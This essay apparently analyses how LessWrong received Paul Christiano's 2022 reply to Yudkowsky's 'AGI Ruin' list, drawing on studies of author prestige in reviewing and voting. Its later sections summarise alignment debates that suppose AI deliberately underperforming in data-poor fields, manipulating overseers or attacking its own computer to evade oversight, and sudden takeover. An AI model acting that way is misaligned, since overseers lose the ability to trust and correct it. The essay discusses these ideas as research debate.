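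Mowshowitz had a large following and nsokolsky did not, but their posts' scores differed by only about a fifth, and nsokolsky's drew more discussion. Neither author worked in AI safety. The two posts probably offer the best available comparison between responses to the list by a famous and an obscure author, since they had the same date, forum and target. However, Mowshowitz's post was more than three times as long, responded to the whole list, and first appeared on his own blog, where many of his regular readers would have seen it. nsokolsky's concentrated on one question that anyone could have an opinion about.

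That question was also close to Christiano's concerns. Christiano disputed whether people could learn from trial and error before the dangerous moment, while nsokolsky asked whether the AI would need trial and error. An AI that needed it would have to run experiments in the world, which take time and which people might notice.

The third author was Jan Kulveit, the alignment researcher who later commented on the reply. His "Continuity Assumptions" discussed whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden, one of the deepest disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky. It got 44 points and 13 comments. Although Kulveit was an established researcher, his post did much worse than one published the same day by nsokolsky, an unknown user. Kulveit's post was short, and its abstract title mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor the list. The title of nsokolsky's post began with "Contra EY", and advertising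 an argument with Yudkowsky may have helped a post more than its author's reputation did.

Two posts from the week after the reply did even worse. On 23 June, a user named dkirmani posted a short collection of 20 critiques of AI safety from Twitter, which got 21 points. The next day, somebody linked to Robin Hanson's essay "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?" The link got 41 points, although Hanson was very well known on the forum and had been debating Yudkowsky in public since at least 2008. Both posts shared other people's writing, which LessWrong readers seldom upvote heavily, so their scores are weak evidence of how the same objections would have fared in an original essay.

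Unknown writers could also score highly that month if they had something unusual to offer, such as long experience in another field. On 21 June, two days after the reply, a user called elspood published lessons for alignment from more than twenty years of failures in software security. It was the fourth-highest-scoring post of the month, with 362 points, and LessWrong released an audio version on its podcast of curated posts eight days later. The post did not criticize Yudkowsky, so it is not evidence of how readers treated dissent from unknown writers.

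### DeepMind's researchers and Alex Lawsen

On 12 August, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their opinions on the list. They rated how much they agreed with each argument and added comments, without revealing who had given which answer. The team later thought it should have asked for two ratings per argument, because people often agreed with an argument as Yudkowsky had stated it but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and a single rating could not show the difference.

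They sided with Christiano on several points. They disagreed most with the claim that somebody had to carry out a pivotal act. One member said most of them thought such an act was unlikely to be necessary. Another doubted that language models were as alien inside as Yudkowsky thought, and expected that people could translate a good part of what GPT-3 was doing into terms they understood. This matters for alignment because if an AI has a recognisable idea of whether it is deceiving people, researchers may be able to find that idea.

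The post had 395 points by May 2025, the second-highest total of any post from August 2022, but only 37 comments. It had nearly eleven points per comment, compared with four for Christiano's reply. Readers seem to have valued it more as information than as one side of an argument. A moderator who curated it said it was helpful to learn which of the list's points had relative consensus and which were controversial, particularly since Yudkowsky claimed in it that failure was almost certain.

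The team's standing was part of that information, because the views of eight professional alignment researchers are evidence of expert opinion in a way that those of eight anonymous strangers would not be. Readers who upvoted the post because it came from DeepMind therefore had a reason beyond snobbery. But DeepMind's name alone was not enough to earn such a high score. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects this post with others by members of the team. The post responding to Yudkowsky has 111 points on the Alignment Forum, where voting is restricted, while two later DeepMind papers on how AI might cause a catastrophe, with eight authors each, have 45 and 36.

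Alex Lawsen's non-specialist reactions to the list appeared in the same month and drew no comments. Like the DeepMind survey, his post responded to the list's numbered claims in a modest tone. Rudeness and lateness therefore don't explain why his post got less attention, since the survey was just as modest and came out about as late.

Standing explains at least some of that gap, but other differences contributed too. The DeepMind team had eight sets of opinions, which let readers see where experts disagreed, and presented them in tables, while Lawsen had one set, barely edited. A reader with time for only one of the two posts had good reason to choose DeepMind's.

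### Criticism of the wider case for doom

Some of Christiano's objections had appeared on LessWrong before. On 19 April, the alignment researcher Andrew Critch published a post against planning for pivotal acts, which he thought had bad consequences and rested on fallacious arguments. One of the DeepMind researchers later cited it to explain why they disliked the whole idea. In a 2025 count, the post had 139 points, and a follow-up from 17 June, two days before the reply, had 97. Critch was a respected researcher and was writing about one of the most controversial parts of Yudkowsky's view, so this objection alone would probably not have made the reply very popular. However, his first post came out before the list had made pivotal acts a widely discussed topic.

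A broader criticism by Katja Grace, another established researcher, was better received. In October she published a set of counterarguments to the basic case that AI threatens humanity's existence. By May 2025 it had 370 karma and 124 comments, and was the second-highest-scoring post of that October. In December she followed it with "Let's think about slowing down AI", one of the five highest-scoring posts of the year. Her counterarguments are a useful benchmark because Grace, like Christiano, was a known insider who took the danger seriously, and she criticised arguments instead of a person. They still got less than half of the reply's karma, but they came four months after the list and were not a response to something the whole forum had just read.

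Quintin Pope explained his unfamiliar theory before he published his objections. He and Alex Turner had kept quiet in June 2022 partly because they expected readers to misunderstand them. By 8 August, LessWrong's curated podcast had carried one of their joint posts, on what human beings can teach researchers about alignment. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) is Pope's long response to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky said that AI was nearly certain to end humanity.

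Pope put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, much lower than Christiano did. Like Christiano, he thought that evolution was a poor guide to training AI, but he gave a more detailed reason. Evolution could directly shape only how people learn and what their brains find rewarding, not the values they ended up with. It also couldn't have made early humans value spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts a network's internal computations, and an AI trained on human writing will have some concept of what people value.

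Pope applied this to one of Yudkowsky's examples, the human love of ice cream, a food that did not exist when taste evolved. Yudkowsky took it as a sign that training for one thing produces a desire for another. Pope answered that ice cream activates reward circuits in the brain, so people who eat it learn to seek it out. He concluded that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions, but admitted that this would not be easy, because they often use a learned reward function whose exact shape they do not know. That is a large concession, and Christiano had been much more worried about the same difficulty.

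Pope noted in the introduction to his post that sceptics tended not to engage with the specific arguments of pessimists like Yudkowsky. He cited Hanson's explanation that small groups with strange beliefs develop their own language, which outsiders do not bother to learn. Pope had learned it, and some readers thought this entitled him to a proper answer. By one account, Yudkowsky offered to respond to a single point of Pope's choosing. One commenter asked why anyone should engage with the alignment community's ideas if its leading figure brushed off somebody who had made the effort to do so. Another replied that Yudkowsky had debated critics extensively and owed nobody a full response, and that his offer was better than ignoring the post.

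Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were grateful for Pope's post but had to work hard to understand it. One with no background in machine learning found it so dense that they wrote their own summary. Another asked whether Pope's optimism would hold if someone deliberately rewarded an AI for doing harm. Readers could accept or reject Christiano's short claims one at a time, but they had to change how they thought about minds before they could see why Pope disagreed.

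In 2024, a LessWrong user called Noosphere89 answered the list point by point in a long comment. Someone who was already discussing the same issue with them found the exchange useful. Because the comment was under a two-year-old post, it never appeared among new posts on the front page, so its reception is almost no evidence of whether readers would have liked it there.

Critics became harsher after Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) opened their response by noting that critics had said the three's own work would destroy the world. They complained that the book offered parables and vague theory instead of evidence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, people argued about whether it was fair to dismiss an argument for being theoretical. The person defending the critique there had neither written it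 nor read the book, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for AI. Unlike Christiano, Barnett and his coauthors were outside opponents, and they were attacking a book for the general public, so even an exact vote total for their critique would be hard to compare with the total for his reply.

### How close are the comparisons?

These are the 2022 cases with known scores, in order of karma. The totals for DeepMind, Grace and Jotto999 are from May 2025, and the rest are from other counts in 2025. Such counts usually differ by less than 5 per cent.

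| Author and standing | Date and forum | Target and tone | Ground shared with the reply | Karma | Comments | Rank that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, senior alignment researcher | 19 June, LessWrong | The list and Yudkowsky's judgement; blunt | – | 900 | 223 | 2 |
| DeepMind team, professional researchers | 12 August, LessWrong | The list; neutral | Pivotal acts, alien concepts | 395 | 37 | 2 |
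| Grace, established researcher | 14 October, LessWrong | The general case for AI risk; constructive | Gaps in the argument for doom | 370 | 124 | 2 |
| Jotto999, forecaster little known in alignment | 20 May, LessWrong | Yudkowsky's record; sharp | Lack of testable predictions | 331 | 112 | 2 |
| Garfinkel, established governance researcher | 19 June, Effective Altruism Forum | Yudkowsky's record; calm | Overconfidence, failed predictions | 285 | 194 | 4 |
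| Mowshowitz, well-known blogger | 13 June, LessWrong | The list; informal | Responds to the same points | 165 | 50 | 16 |
| Critch, established researcher | 19 April, LessWrong | Pivotal acts; critical | Pivotal acts | 139 | 55 | 10 or lower |
| nsokolsky, little known | 13 June, LessWrong | The list; questioning | Doubts about sudden takeover | 137 | 72 | About 30 |
| Kulveit, established researcher | 13 June, LessWrong | An underlying assumption; analytical | Gradual progress | 44 | 13 | About 100 |
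| Hanson, famous sceptic, linked by another user | 24 June, LessWrong | Early work on AI risk; sceptical | Little | 41 | 14 | Below 100 |
| dkirmani, little known | 23 June, LessWrong | AI safety; collected remarks | Little | 21 | 16 | Below 100 |

Established and little-known authors appear at both ends of the table, although the highest little-known author is well below DeepMind and Grace. There are so few cases that moving one or two would change the pattern. The selection is also skewed, because an obscure criticism that got five points is much less likely to turn up than one that got 300.

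No pair here isolates the effect of Christiano's seniority, because no unknown author published a similarly broad and competent answer to the list on the same forum in the same fortnight. The 13 June posts by Mowshowitz and nsokolsky come closest to a fair test of fame. They suggest that a well-known name did not multiply a response's score several times over, but Mowshowitz was known as a blogger and disclaimed any expertise. The difference in reception between Lawsen and the DeepMind team gives more support to the idea that standing helped, but it includes the value of hearing from eight experts at once.

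Christiano's other posts may be a better control for the effect of his name. On 25 June, six days after the reply, he posted a link to an OpenAI paper on using AI to find flaws in written work, and it got 137 points, the same as nsokolsky's post. Two of his other posts from 2022, on prizes for ELK proposals and on detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems, got 150 and 138. These were technical posts for a smaller audience, and one was only a link, so they understate how much his name could raise the score of a post on whether humanity was doomed. Still, the reply got about six times as many points as any of them.

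Yudkowsky's scores varied just as much. About two hours after the reply appeared, he published a post challenging readers to write about corrigibility. It had 125 points when "AGI Ruin" had 940.

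## Does an author's standing change how readers judge the same text?

An author's name can raise a post's score by bringing it more readers (an exposure effect) or by making readers think better of it (a judgement effect). Only a judgement effect would mean that people valued Christiano's objections more highly because they were his.

### More readers or kinder readers

A post's karma is roughly the number of readers times the share who upvote it times the average weight of their votes, minus the same product for downvotes. The invented figures below apply this formula to one text published under four sets of conditions. In each, every vote is worth two points and 1 per cent of readers downvote the text.

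| Author | Readers | Share who upvote | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1,000 | 10% | 180 |
| Known, with more readers | 4,000 | 10% | 720 |
| Known, with kinder readers | 1,000 | 15% | 280 |
| Known, with more and kinder readers | 4,000 | 15% | 1,120 |

With four times as many readers, the text earns four times the karma, even if readers think no better of it. Suppose it would earn 200 points from 1,000 readers and 800 from 4,000. If the author's name increases upvotes by half, it adds 100 points in the first case and 400 in the second.

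People who open a post because of its author may care less about its subject and so vote less often. On LessWrong, a known author may also attract more long-standing users, whose strong votes count for more. Karma then keeps the post on the front page, which brings in more readers. Vote totals can't separate these effects, because they don't show how many people read a post and decided not to vote. Researchers have to separate them with experiments that show people the same text under different names.

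### Reviewers who can see the author's name

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this with a single finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so their employer's prestige could not explain any difference in the reviews. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, in an email that named Smith, Inoua or neither.

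Of those who replied, 38.5 per cent agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Naming Smith therefore brought in about a quarter more reviewers than naming nobody. The small difference between naming Inoua and naming nobody could easily have been due to chance.

To measure the effect on judgement, the researchers looked only at the 313 reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author. Each reviewer then received a manuscript with either one author's name on it or none.

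| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Smith's name also led reviewers to give more favorable answers to specific questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions, which they could have judged from the paper alone.

In this experiment, the author's standing affected judgement much more than exposure. The reverse could easily be true on a forum, because an editor approaches reviewers one at a time, while LessWrong readers choose from a list in which popular posts stay visible for longer. The experiment also compared a Nobel laureate with a near-unknown, using one paper in one field. Christiano was well known within a small field, as were several of the other critics.

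Reviewers who accepted an invitation naming Inoua were milder than those who learned his name only after accepting. This offset most of the disadvantage of showing his name, and the remaining gap with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. Something similar may happen on a forum, where people who open an unknown author's post have chosen to give them a chance. Their votes would then understate how harshly other readers would judge the same text.

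In the experiment, more experienced researchers were especially willing to review Smith's paper, but his name did not affect their verdicts more than it affected other reviewers'. If LessWrong's veterans behave the same way, their heavier votes add to the advantage a known author gets from being read, but the author's name biases their judgments no more than other voters'.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, found a smaller effect across many papers. They ran the reviewing for a conference on web search and data mining, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. They used the second pair's scores to measure the paper's quality. For papers of equal measured quality, the odds that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend acceptance were 1.63 times as high if one of the authors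 was famous. If such a reviewer would otherwise accept 30 per cent of papers of a given quality, a famous author would raise that to about 41 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with odds from about 1.05 to 2.5 times as high.

The reviewers had first said which papers they wanted to read. Those who could see names asked for 22 per cent fewer papers and somewhat preferred papers from top universities and companies, but they showed no clear preference for famous individuals. These choices complicate the result for review scores, because a reviewer might request a paper after knowing and liking the author's earlier work. The two groups may therefore have differed in who read each paper as well as in what they could see.

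Other studies give more mixed results. In an experiment with 1,498 papers at an economics journal, summarised by Tomkins and colleagues, authors from middling institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were, but those from the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way. A medical journal sent 256 reviewers a fabricated study that listed two past presidents of a surgeons' academy as its authors. Among the 119 who completed a review, those who saw the names were more favourable. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior coauthors. But *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (Information Matters, 2022) describes work in which hiding names reduced the bias towards prestigious authors less than the researchers had hoped.

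In the best-known demonstration, which is also one of the weakest, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under false names and from invented, obscure institutions. Nine went through full review unrecognised, and eight of those were rejected. Some of the eight rejections may have been bad luck, because reviewers often disagree even when nobody changes the names. When a machine learning conference sent some papers through two separate committees, the results implied that only 38 to 64 per cent of accepted papers would have been accepted again.

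### Usernames on a discussion site

In a 2023 paper, Sean Taylor and colleagues reported an experiment under conditions much closer to LessWrong's, on a news discussion site similar to Reddit. For 89 weeks, the site randomly showed or hid the commenter's username each time someone viewed a comment. The data cover nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people, and more than 6,400 viewers. Because the comment appeared either way, the experiment mostly measured how the name affected voting, with little influence from who chose to read.

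Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024) reran the analysis on the original data in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*. Commenters with better reputations got more upvotes even when viewers could not see their names, presumably because they wrote better comments. The link between reputation and upvotes was stronger when names were visible, and the original study attributed 28 per cent of that link to the name. Chand and colleagues estimated 26 per cent, or 25 per cent with a different statistical model.

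Names mattered more for downvotes. Well-regarded commenters got fewer of them, and about 60 per cent of that advantage came from viewers being able to see their names. People may hesitate to downvote someone they respect, or assume that person has a better argument than they can see. Christiano could have benefited from this on LessWrong, where a strong downvote from a long-standing user can remove many points at once.

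Chand and colleagues calculated that a writer's name accounted for as much as 61 per cent of the link between reputation and downvotes, though they describe this figure as the share of the variation in voting explained by identity effects. Their whole model explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in downvotes and 7 per cent in upvotes, so most of what led someone to vote had nothing to do with reputation as they measured it.

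This is probably the best evidence on how LessWrong users would treat a known name, but it concerns short comments on a general news site, and readers may rely more on a name when judging a long technical post. LessWrong has a tool that hides authors' names, but comparing its users with everyone else would not replace a randomised experiment, because people who choose to guard against the influence of names may vote differently even without the tool.

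### Early votes and visible popularity

A name can also help indirectly if it brings early votes and those votes influence later readers. Muchnik et al. (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of early votes on another Reddit-like site. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote at the start. The votes had to be random because a comment with a high score may simply be good, as MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* explains.

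The artificial upvote made the first person to see a comment 32 per cent more likely to vote it up, and raised final scores by 25 per cent on average. A downvote had no lasting effect, because some people followed it and others corrected it. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), Taylor, one of the coauthors, explains how they checked whether the early upvote merely drew in more generous voters. They found little sign of this. The same groups of people cast a larger share of upvotes, which suggests that the visible score changed some opinions.

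Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, partly replicated the experiment on Reddit. For five months, their program picked a new post every two minutes and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, sometimes after a delay of up to an hour. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, they followed 93,019 posts and found that a single vote had a large effect on a post's score four days later.

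A LessWrong post, *Meta*, applied the 2013 result to the site's karma. Its author had once opposed scoring comments, but had mostly changed their mind after seeing how well LessWrong's members used the system. The result is a reason to give more weight to a veteran author's head start of a few points, since those points might attract more upvotes. But even if an early lead had increased the reply's final score by 25 per cent, a post with 900 points would still have had 720 without it.

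Popularity can produce very unequal results even when nobody is famous. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered 14,341 people free downloads of 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where each person could see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

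In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did among people who chose independently. The inequality grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Another version with 2,930 participants from different backgrounds gave similar results.

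LessWrong's front page works more like the ordered list than the grid, since it ranks posts partly by karma. If June 2022 could be replayed eight times, a good answer to Yudkowsky would probably do well each time, but its lead over other critiques might vary widely. Some of Christiano's lead could therefore be luck that later votes magnified.

A recent experiment suggests that much of this effect comes from attracting readers. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same ten posts in varying order. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose to read it by about 40 per cent, though few participants mentioned position when explaining their choices. But neither a post's position nor its vote count changed how relevant, trustworthy or well made people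 thought it was.

This seems to conflict with the finding that one early upvote changes later votes. Chan and colleagues used only posts that were already popular, so people may have learned little from the counts, and they asked for ratings in a study instead of observing real votes. It is also possible that a visible score makes people more willing to vote without greatly changing their opinion of the text. Under either explanation, a high place on LessWrong's front page would have helped the reply mainly by getting it read.

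### Criticism from inside the group

Christiano was also an insider, and people seem to take criticism better from members of their own group. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues have studied this since 2002. In a typical experiment, Australians read critical remarks about Australians, attributed to either an Australian or a foreigner. They were less defensive when the critic was Australian, partly because they assumed the criticism was meant to help.

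This may explain why LessWrong's readers would listen more patiently to Christiano than to a sceptic who thought the whole subject was foolish. He listed 19 agreements before his disagreements, which made it clear that he belonged to the community. Belonging explains less about why he did better than other critics in the community, such as Jan Kulveit.

The parallel is also imperfect because Christiano was mostly criticising one man. Admirers of MIRI may have seen that as criticism of their group, but Yudkowsky had just written that nearly everyone in AI safety was doing useless work. Researchers he had insulted could reasonably have read the reply as a defence of them, and they would have had no reason to be defensive.

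### When is it reasonable to favour a senior author?

Christiano gave little argument for many of his disagreements. A reader who sees a bare claim that AI can greatly speed up alignment research has to judge it partly by who made it. Christiano had spent years on the problem, and it would be odd to give his opinion no more weight than a stranger's. An upvote on LessWrong also officially means wanting to see more of something, and readers may reasonably want to see more of what experienced researchers think even when they suspect a particular researcher is wrong.

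A sensible reader could rate identical texts differently depending on who wrote them, because even a careful reader can misjudge a text. In the web search experiment, scores from two reviewers who had read the same paper without seeing the names had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a reader would best estimate quality by giving about 38 per cent of the weight to their own impression and the rest to what they would expect from the author. As an invented example, suppose someone's first impression of a post is 8 out of 10, and they would normally expect 7 from a senior researcher and 5 from an unknown one. They should rate the post about 7.4 if the senior researcher wrote it and about 6.1 if the unknown one did.

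For this reason, a difference between named and anonymous reviews does not prove that reviewers are unfair. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* suggests that if well-known authors did well only because their work was better, their acceptance rates would be the same whether or not reviewers saw their names. That would be true if reviewers could measure quality exactly. When they can't, knowing an author's record can help them correct their mistakes. Tomkins and colleagues left open whether reviewers should use such information.

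But readers should give an author's name less weight as they learn more about the text. Someone who has found a flaw in an argument gains little by recalling that the author is usually right. The finance reviewers had the full paper and were supposed to examine it, yet Smith's name cut the rejection rate from 48 to 23 per cent. His record is unlikely to have been such strong evidence that this paper's data supported its conclusions.

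Deference also becomes less useful when everyone does it. A post gets the same score whether a hundred people upvote it after checking it, or ten check it and ninety trust the author or the score, but the second total contains far fewer independent opinions. Those votes then add to the author's reputation, which the next readers may treat as fresh evidence. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in science in 1968, arguing that scientists who are already famous get most of the recognition for new work. *The present and future of peer review* similarly warns that small biases can add up to large disparities when many people make decisions within the same system.

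Christiano's expertise also gave readers good reason to trust only some parts of his reply. His record in alignment research was a reason to take his views on training AI seriously, but it was less of a reason to trust his views on how governments would respond to an AI company with overwhelming power. He was not a specialist in how Yudkowsky reasons either, and even Rohin Shah, who agreed with almost everything else in the reply, would not vouch for that part.

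Both Christiano and Yudkowsky also had standing. Yudkowsky had founded the forum and worked on the problem for longer, so a reader who simply deferred to the more eminent person would have sided with him. Deference might explain why people preferred Christiano's criticism to an unknown author's, but it isn't enough to decide between two prominent people who disagree. Readers had to consider the arguments, or decide whose record counted for more on each question.

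### Other explanations for the reply's success

Several features of the reply would have helped it under any name, including its unusual breadth. With 27 disagreements, it was likely to include something that a doubtful reader had already half thought. If each point independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing this, about 75 per cent of readers would find at least one, compared with 5 per cent for a post that made a single objection. Breadth also gives people more to dislike, but LessWrong users who like one section and are indifferent to the rest can still upvote the post. Breadth can't be the main explanation, though, since Zvi Mowshowitz had answered the entire list six days earlier and received less than a fifth as much karma.

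Readers may also have been relieved. They had spent eleven weeks with the idea of dying with dignity and two with 43 reasons to expect death, and now an expert was telling them that much of this was overconfident. At least one reader said that Christiano's estimate of the risk had made them feel much better. But readers gave the list slightly more karma than the reply, which suggests that they didn't want only comfort, and the points on which Christiano agreed with the list weren't comforting either. Relief probably also depended on who was offering it, since people have little reason to feel reassured by someone who knows little about a danger.

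The reply came out at a good time, two weeks after the list, when people had had time to read it and form objections but were still arguing about it. The moderators promoted the reply within days, while attention was high. DeepMind's researchers published their survey eight weeks later and got less than half as many points. But the other answers posted on LessWrong in the same two weeks as the reply did worse than DeepMind's, so good timing was not enough.

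People also wanted an answer to "AGI Ruin" before Christiano wrote one, especially critics who had kept their objections to themselves. A post that says what many people already believe can quickly get their votes without changing their minds.

This explanation is hard to separate from Christiano's standing, because it depends on what readers were waiting for. If they wanted any competent answer to the list, an unknown author could have supplied it. But Sam Marks had expected a rebuttal from someone more established, and the moderator who curated the reply wanted to show that views in the field differed, which required an author whose opinion counted as part of the field's. Mowshowitz, a famous writer who disclaimed technical knowledge, had already written a long answer, and plenty of demand evidently remained. That is some reason to think readers wanted an expert, though they may have just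 found Christiano's answer better.

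## How has the reply's standing held up since 2022?

LessWrong's members voted again on the posts of 2022 in January 2024 and ranked the reply third, after "AGI Ruin" (first) and "Death with Dignity" (second). Events have since begun to provide evidence about some of Christiano's claims, but in 2026 readers still disagreed about whether it favoured him or Yudkowsky.

### The annual review

Of the 5,330 posts from 2022, 579 received preliminary votes. Members could then review the 363 posts that had at least two votes, and the 168 posts that got at least one review went on to the final vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 161 of these finished with a positive score.

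*The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) lists the reply fourth after the first stage, behind Yudkowsky's two posts and "Simulators", an essay about language models. "Simulators" fell to fifteenth in the final vote, so the reply's rise to third owed more to that drop than to new enthusiasm for Christiano. The reply still ranked behind both of Yudkowsky's posts.

The voters were a small, experienced group. According to *Vote in the LessWrong Review*, only people who had registered before 2021 could vote, a rule that excluded everyone who had come to the site because of the argument in June 2022. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* records 238 voters in the previous year's review. According to *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, the post that opened the review, the team also planned to publish separate results for users with at least 1,000 karma. The team gives those users' votes more weight when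 it compiles collections of the best posts.

Voters gave a post 1 if it was good, 4 if it was quite important and 9 if it was extremely important. Each voter had 500 points, and a vote used points roughly in proportion to the square of its strength, so voters had to be selective with their nines. They could also vote against posts, and one user pointed out that the most effective strategy was to give −1 to many of them, recalling that some people had done so. A post could therefore receive a few negative votes without anyone objecting to it in particular.

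The final ranking differs a good deal from the ranking by karma:

| Post | Karma in 2025 | Rank in the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| The list | 905 | 1 |
| "Death with Dignity" | 338 | 2 |
| The reply | 887 | 3 |
| Grace's counterarguments | 370 | 18 |
| Critch on pivotal acts | 139 | 88 |
| Mowshowitz's answer to the list | 165 | 113 |
| The DeepMind survey | 395 | 116 |
| Jotto999 on Yudkowsky's forecasts | 331 | 133 |

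Jotto999's post had almost as much karma as "Death with Dignity" but finished 131 places lower, so readers had evidently enjoyed some posts in 2022 that they did not consider important later. They still considered the reply important, and it kept its lead over the other criticisms. The answers that nsokolsky, Kulveit and Lawsen wrote to the list are not among the 161 posts with positive scores.

The reply's ranking is some evidence that it had lasting value, but Christiano's name could also have helped. Members had to remember a post before they could nominate it, which favours famous authors and arguments. Expertise alone was not enough for a similar ranking, since DeepMind's survey presented the views of eight professional researchers and finished more than a hundred places below Christiano's reply.

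Being about AI also helped the reply. The top seven posts were all about AI, and one member had warned that AI posts might crowd out everything else because the readership had shifted towards AI. But this shift would have helped the other criticisms of Yudkowsky too, so it can't explain why the reply did so much better than they did.

### Kosoy's two camps

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who had worked with MIRI for years, published a long, mostly critical review of the reply on 27 December 2023, between the nominations and the final vote. As a separate post, the review got 172 points, slightly more than Mowshowitz's answer to the list.

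Kosoy treated Christiano and Yudkowsky as representatives of two camps. She called Christiano's camp "Prosers", after "prosaic alignment", the attempt to align AI built with roughly today's methods. Prosers tend to expect gradual progress and value experiments. She called the other camp "Poets", who tend to be more pessimistic, expect sudden progress and put more weight on theory. She thought that most safety researchers at AI companies were Prosers and that researchers at MIRI were mostly Poets, and she counted herself a Poet. She hoped the names were too ridiculous for anyone to turn into a tribal division.

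She thought the reply was a reasonable place to start learning how the camps differ. But Christiano often answered Yudkowsky without first explaining what Yudkowsky had said, which made the reply hard to follow in places. She also thought that Yudkowsky's personal quirks had influenced the reply's tone and many of its details.

### Her case for a faster takeoff

Kosoy traced many of the disagreements to "takeoff speed", meaning how gradual or abrupt AI's progress is, not when AI arrives. She found a fairly fast takeoff plausible for two reasons.

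The first was that existing AI lacked several abilities that humans have. She expected each to require a real advance in algorithms, so progress would come in spurts. She therefore expected powerful AI later than either Christiano or Yudkowsky did, which was part of why she was more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

The second concerned self-improvement. Christiano expected AI to get gradually better at improving AI, just as it does at anything else. Kosoy's theoretical models suggested that a strong ability to self-improve might appear early and then dominate everything that followed.

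Kosoy made the point with a model that Christiano had used himself, in which AI's ability *x* grows at a rate proportional to *x*². The curve is a hyperbola, which rises smoothly to infinity at a definite date. Christiano had also argued that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, so ability doesn't jump when the new one catches up. Kosoy combined the two ideas by using two hyperbolas, one for AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways, such as by writing tools, and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself. Ability at any time is the higher of the two curves.

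If ability *x* grows at a rate of *kx*², the time left before it becomes infinite is 1/(*kx*). Suppose the new method has a *k* five times as large as the old one. When the two methods are equally good, the time left under the new one is only a fifth as long. A singularity that had seemed ten years away would now be two years away, even without a jump in ability.

This is a strong objection to part of Christiano's case. He relied on continuous progress to give people warning, but in Kosoy's model progress is continuous and the warning is misleading. The model describes reality only if some method of self-improvement has a much larger *k*. Her models gave her a reason to think one does, but neither she nor Christiano could point to a measurement.

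### Her doubts about Christiano's alignment hopes

Yudkowsky had written that there was no plan for alignment. Kosoy thought Christiano did have at least a rough one, prosaic alignment, but she gave four reasons to doubt it.

She worried first about systems that develop goals of their own during training. She thought this was more likely the less developers understand about how an AI works and the more they rely on brute force to make it capable. She argued that if people understood agents properly, they could design one around a goal they had chosen.

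Christiano hoped to control such systems partly through factored cognition, which splits an AI's work into small steps so that each human overseer checks one step and sees very little else. This gives the AI fewer opportunities to manipulate the overseer. Kosoy answered that the AI might attack the computer it runs on instead. She also doubted that people could divide up the work this way. People can check a formal proof line by line, but following a complicated informal argument may require learning a new way of thinking, which nobody can pick up from a fragment.

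Her third objection was to training AI by imitation. A language model that learns to predict human text is penalised for every mismatch, so matching British or American spelling counts in the same way as getting the facts right. She concluded that imitating people well enough to do a task is much harder than doing the task, and that a well-designed agent would need far fewer resources than an imitator. After imitation, developers can train the model further by rewarding success, as they already did in 2023, but the result no longer simulates a human and so loses whatever safety the imitation provided.

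Finally, nobody understood why deep learning generalises as it does. Christiano had said much the same, but hoped that researchers would learn a lot in advance. Kosoy agreed that they would learn something, but feared they would not learn enough in time unless people stopped building more powerful systems.

She also disputed Christiano's view that training would weed out systems that hid their abilities, arguing that an AI trained in a field with plenty of data could deliberately fail in a field with little. She questioned his comparison with breeding friendly people because breeders could start with friendly humans who already exist, whereas nobody has found an aligned superhuman AI to start from.

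### Overconfidence and the "missing mood"

Kosoy was quite sympathetic to the charge that Yudkowsky was overconfident. She agreed that he made many confident claims based on only vague arguments, and called his prediction about the Higgs boson "incredibly biased". She also agreed that checking work is easier than producing it, that Yudkowsky had failed to acknowledge this, and that he had overstated how much humanity depended on him alone. These concessions are more significant because she shared much of his pessimism and had less reason than most to welcome an attack on him.

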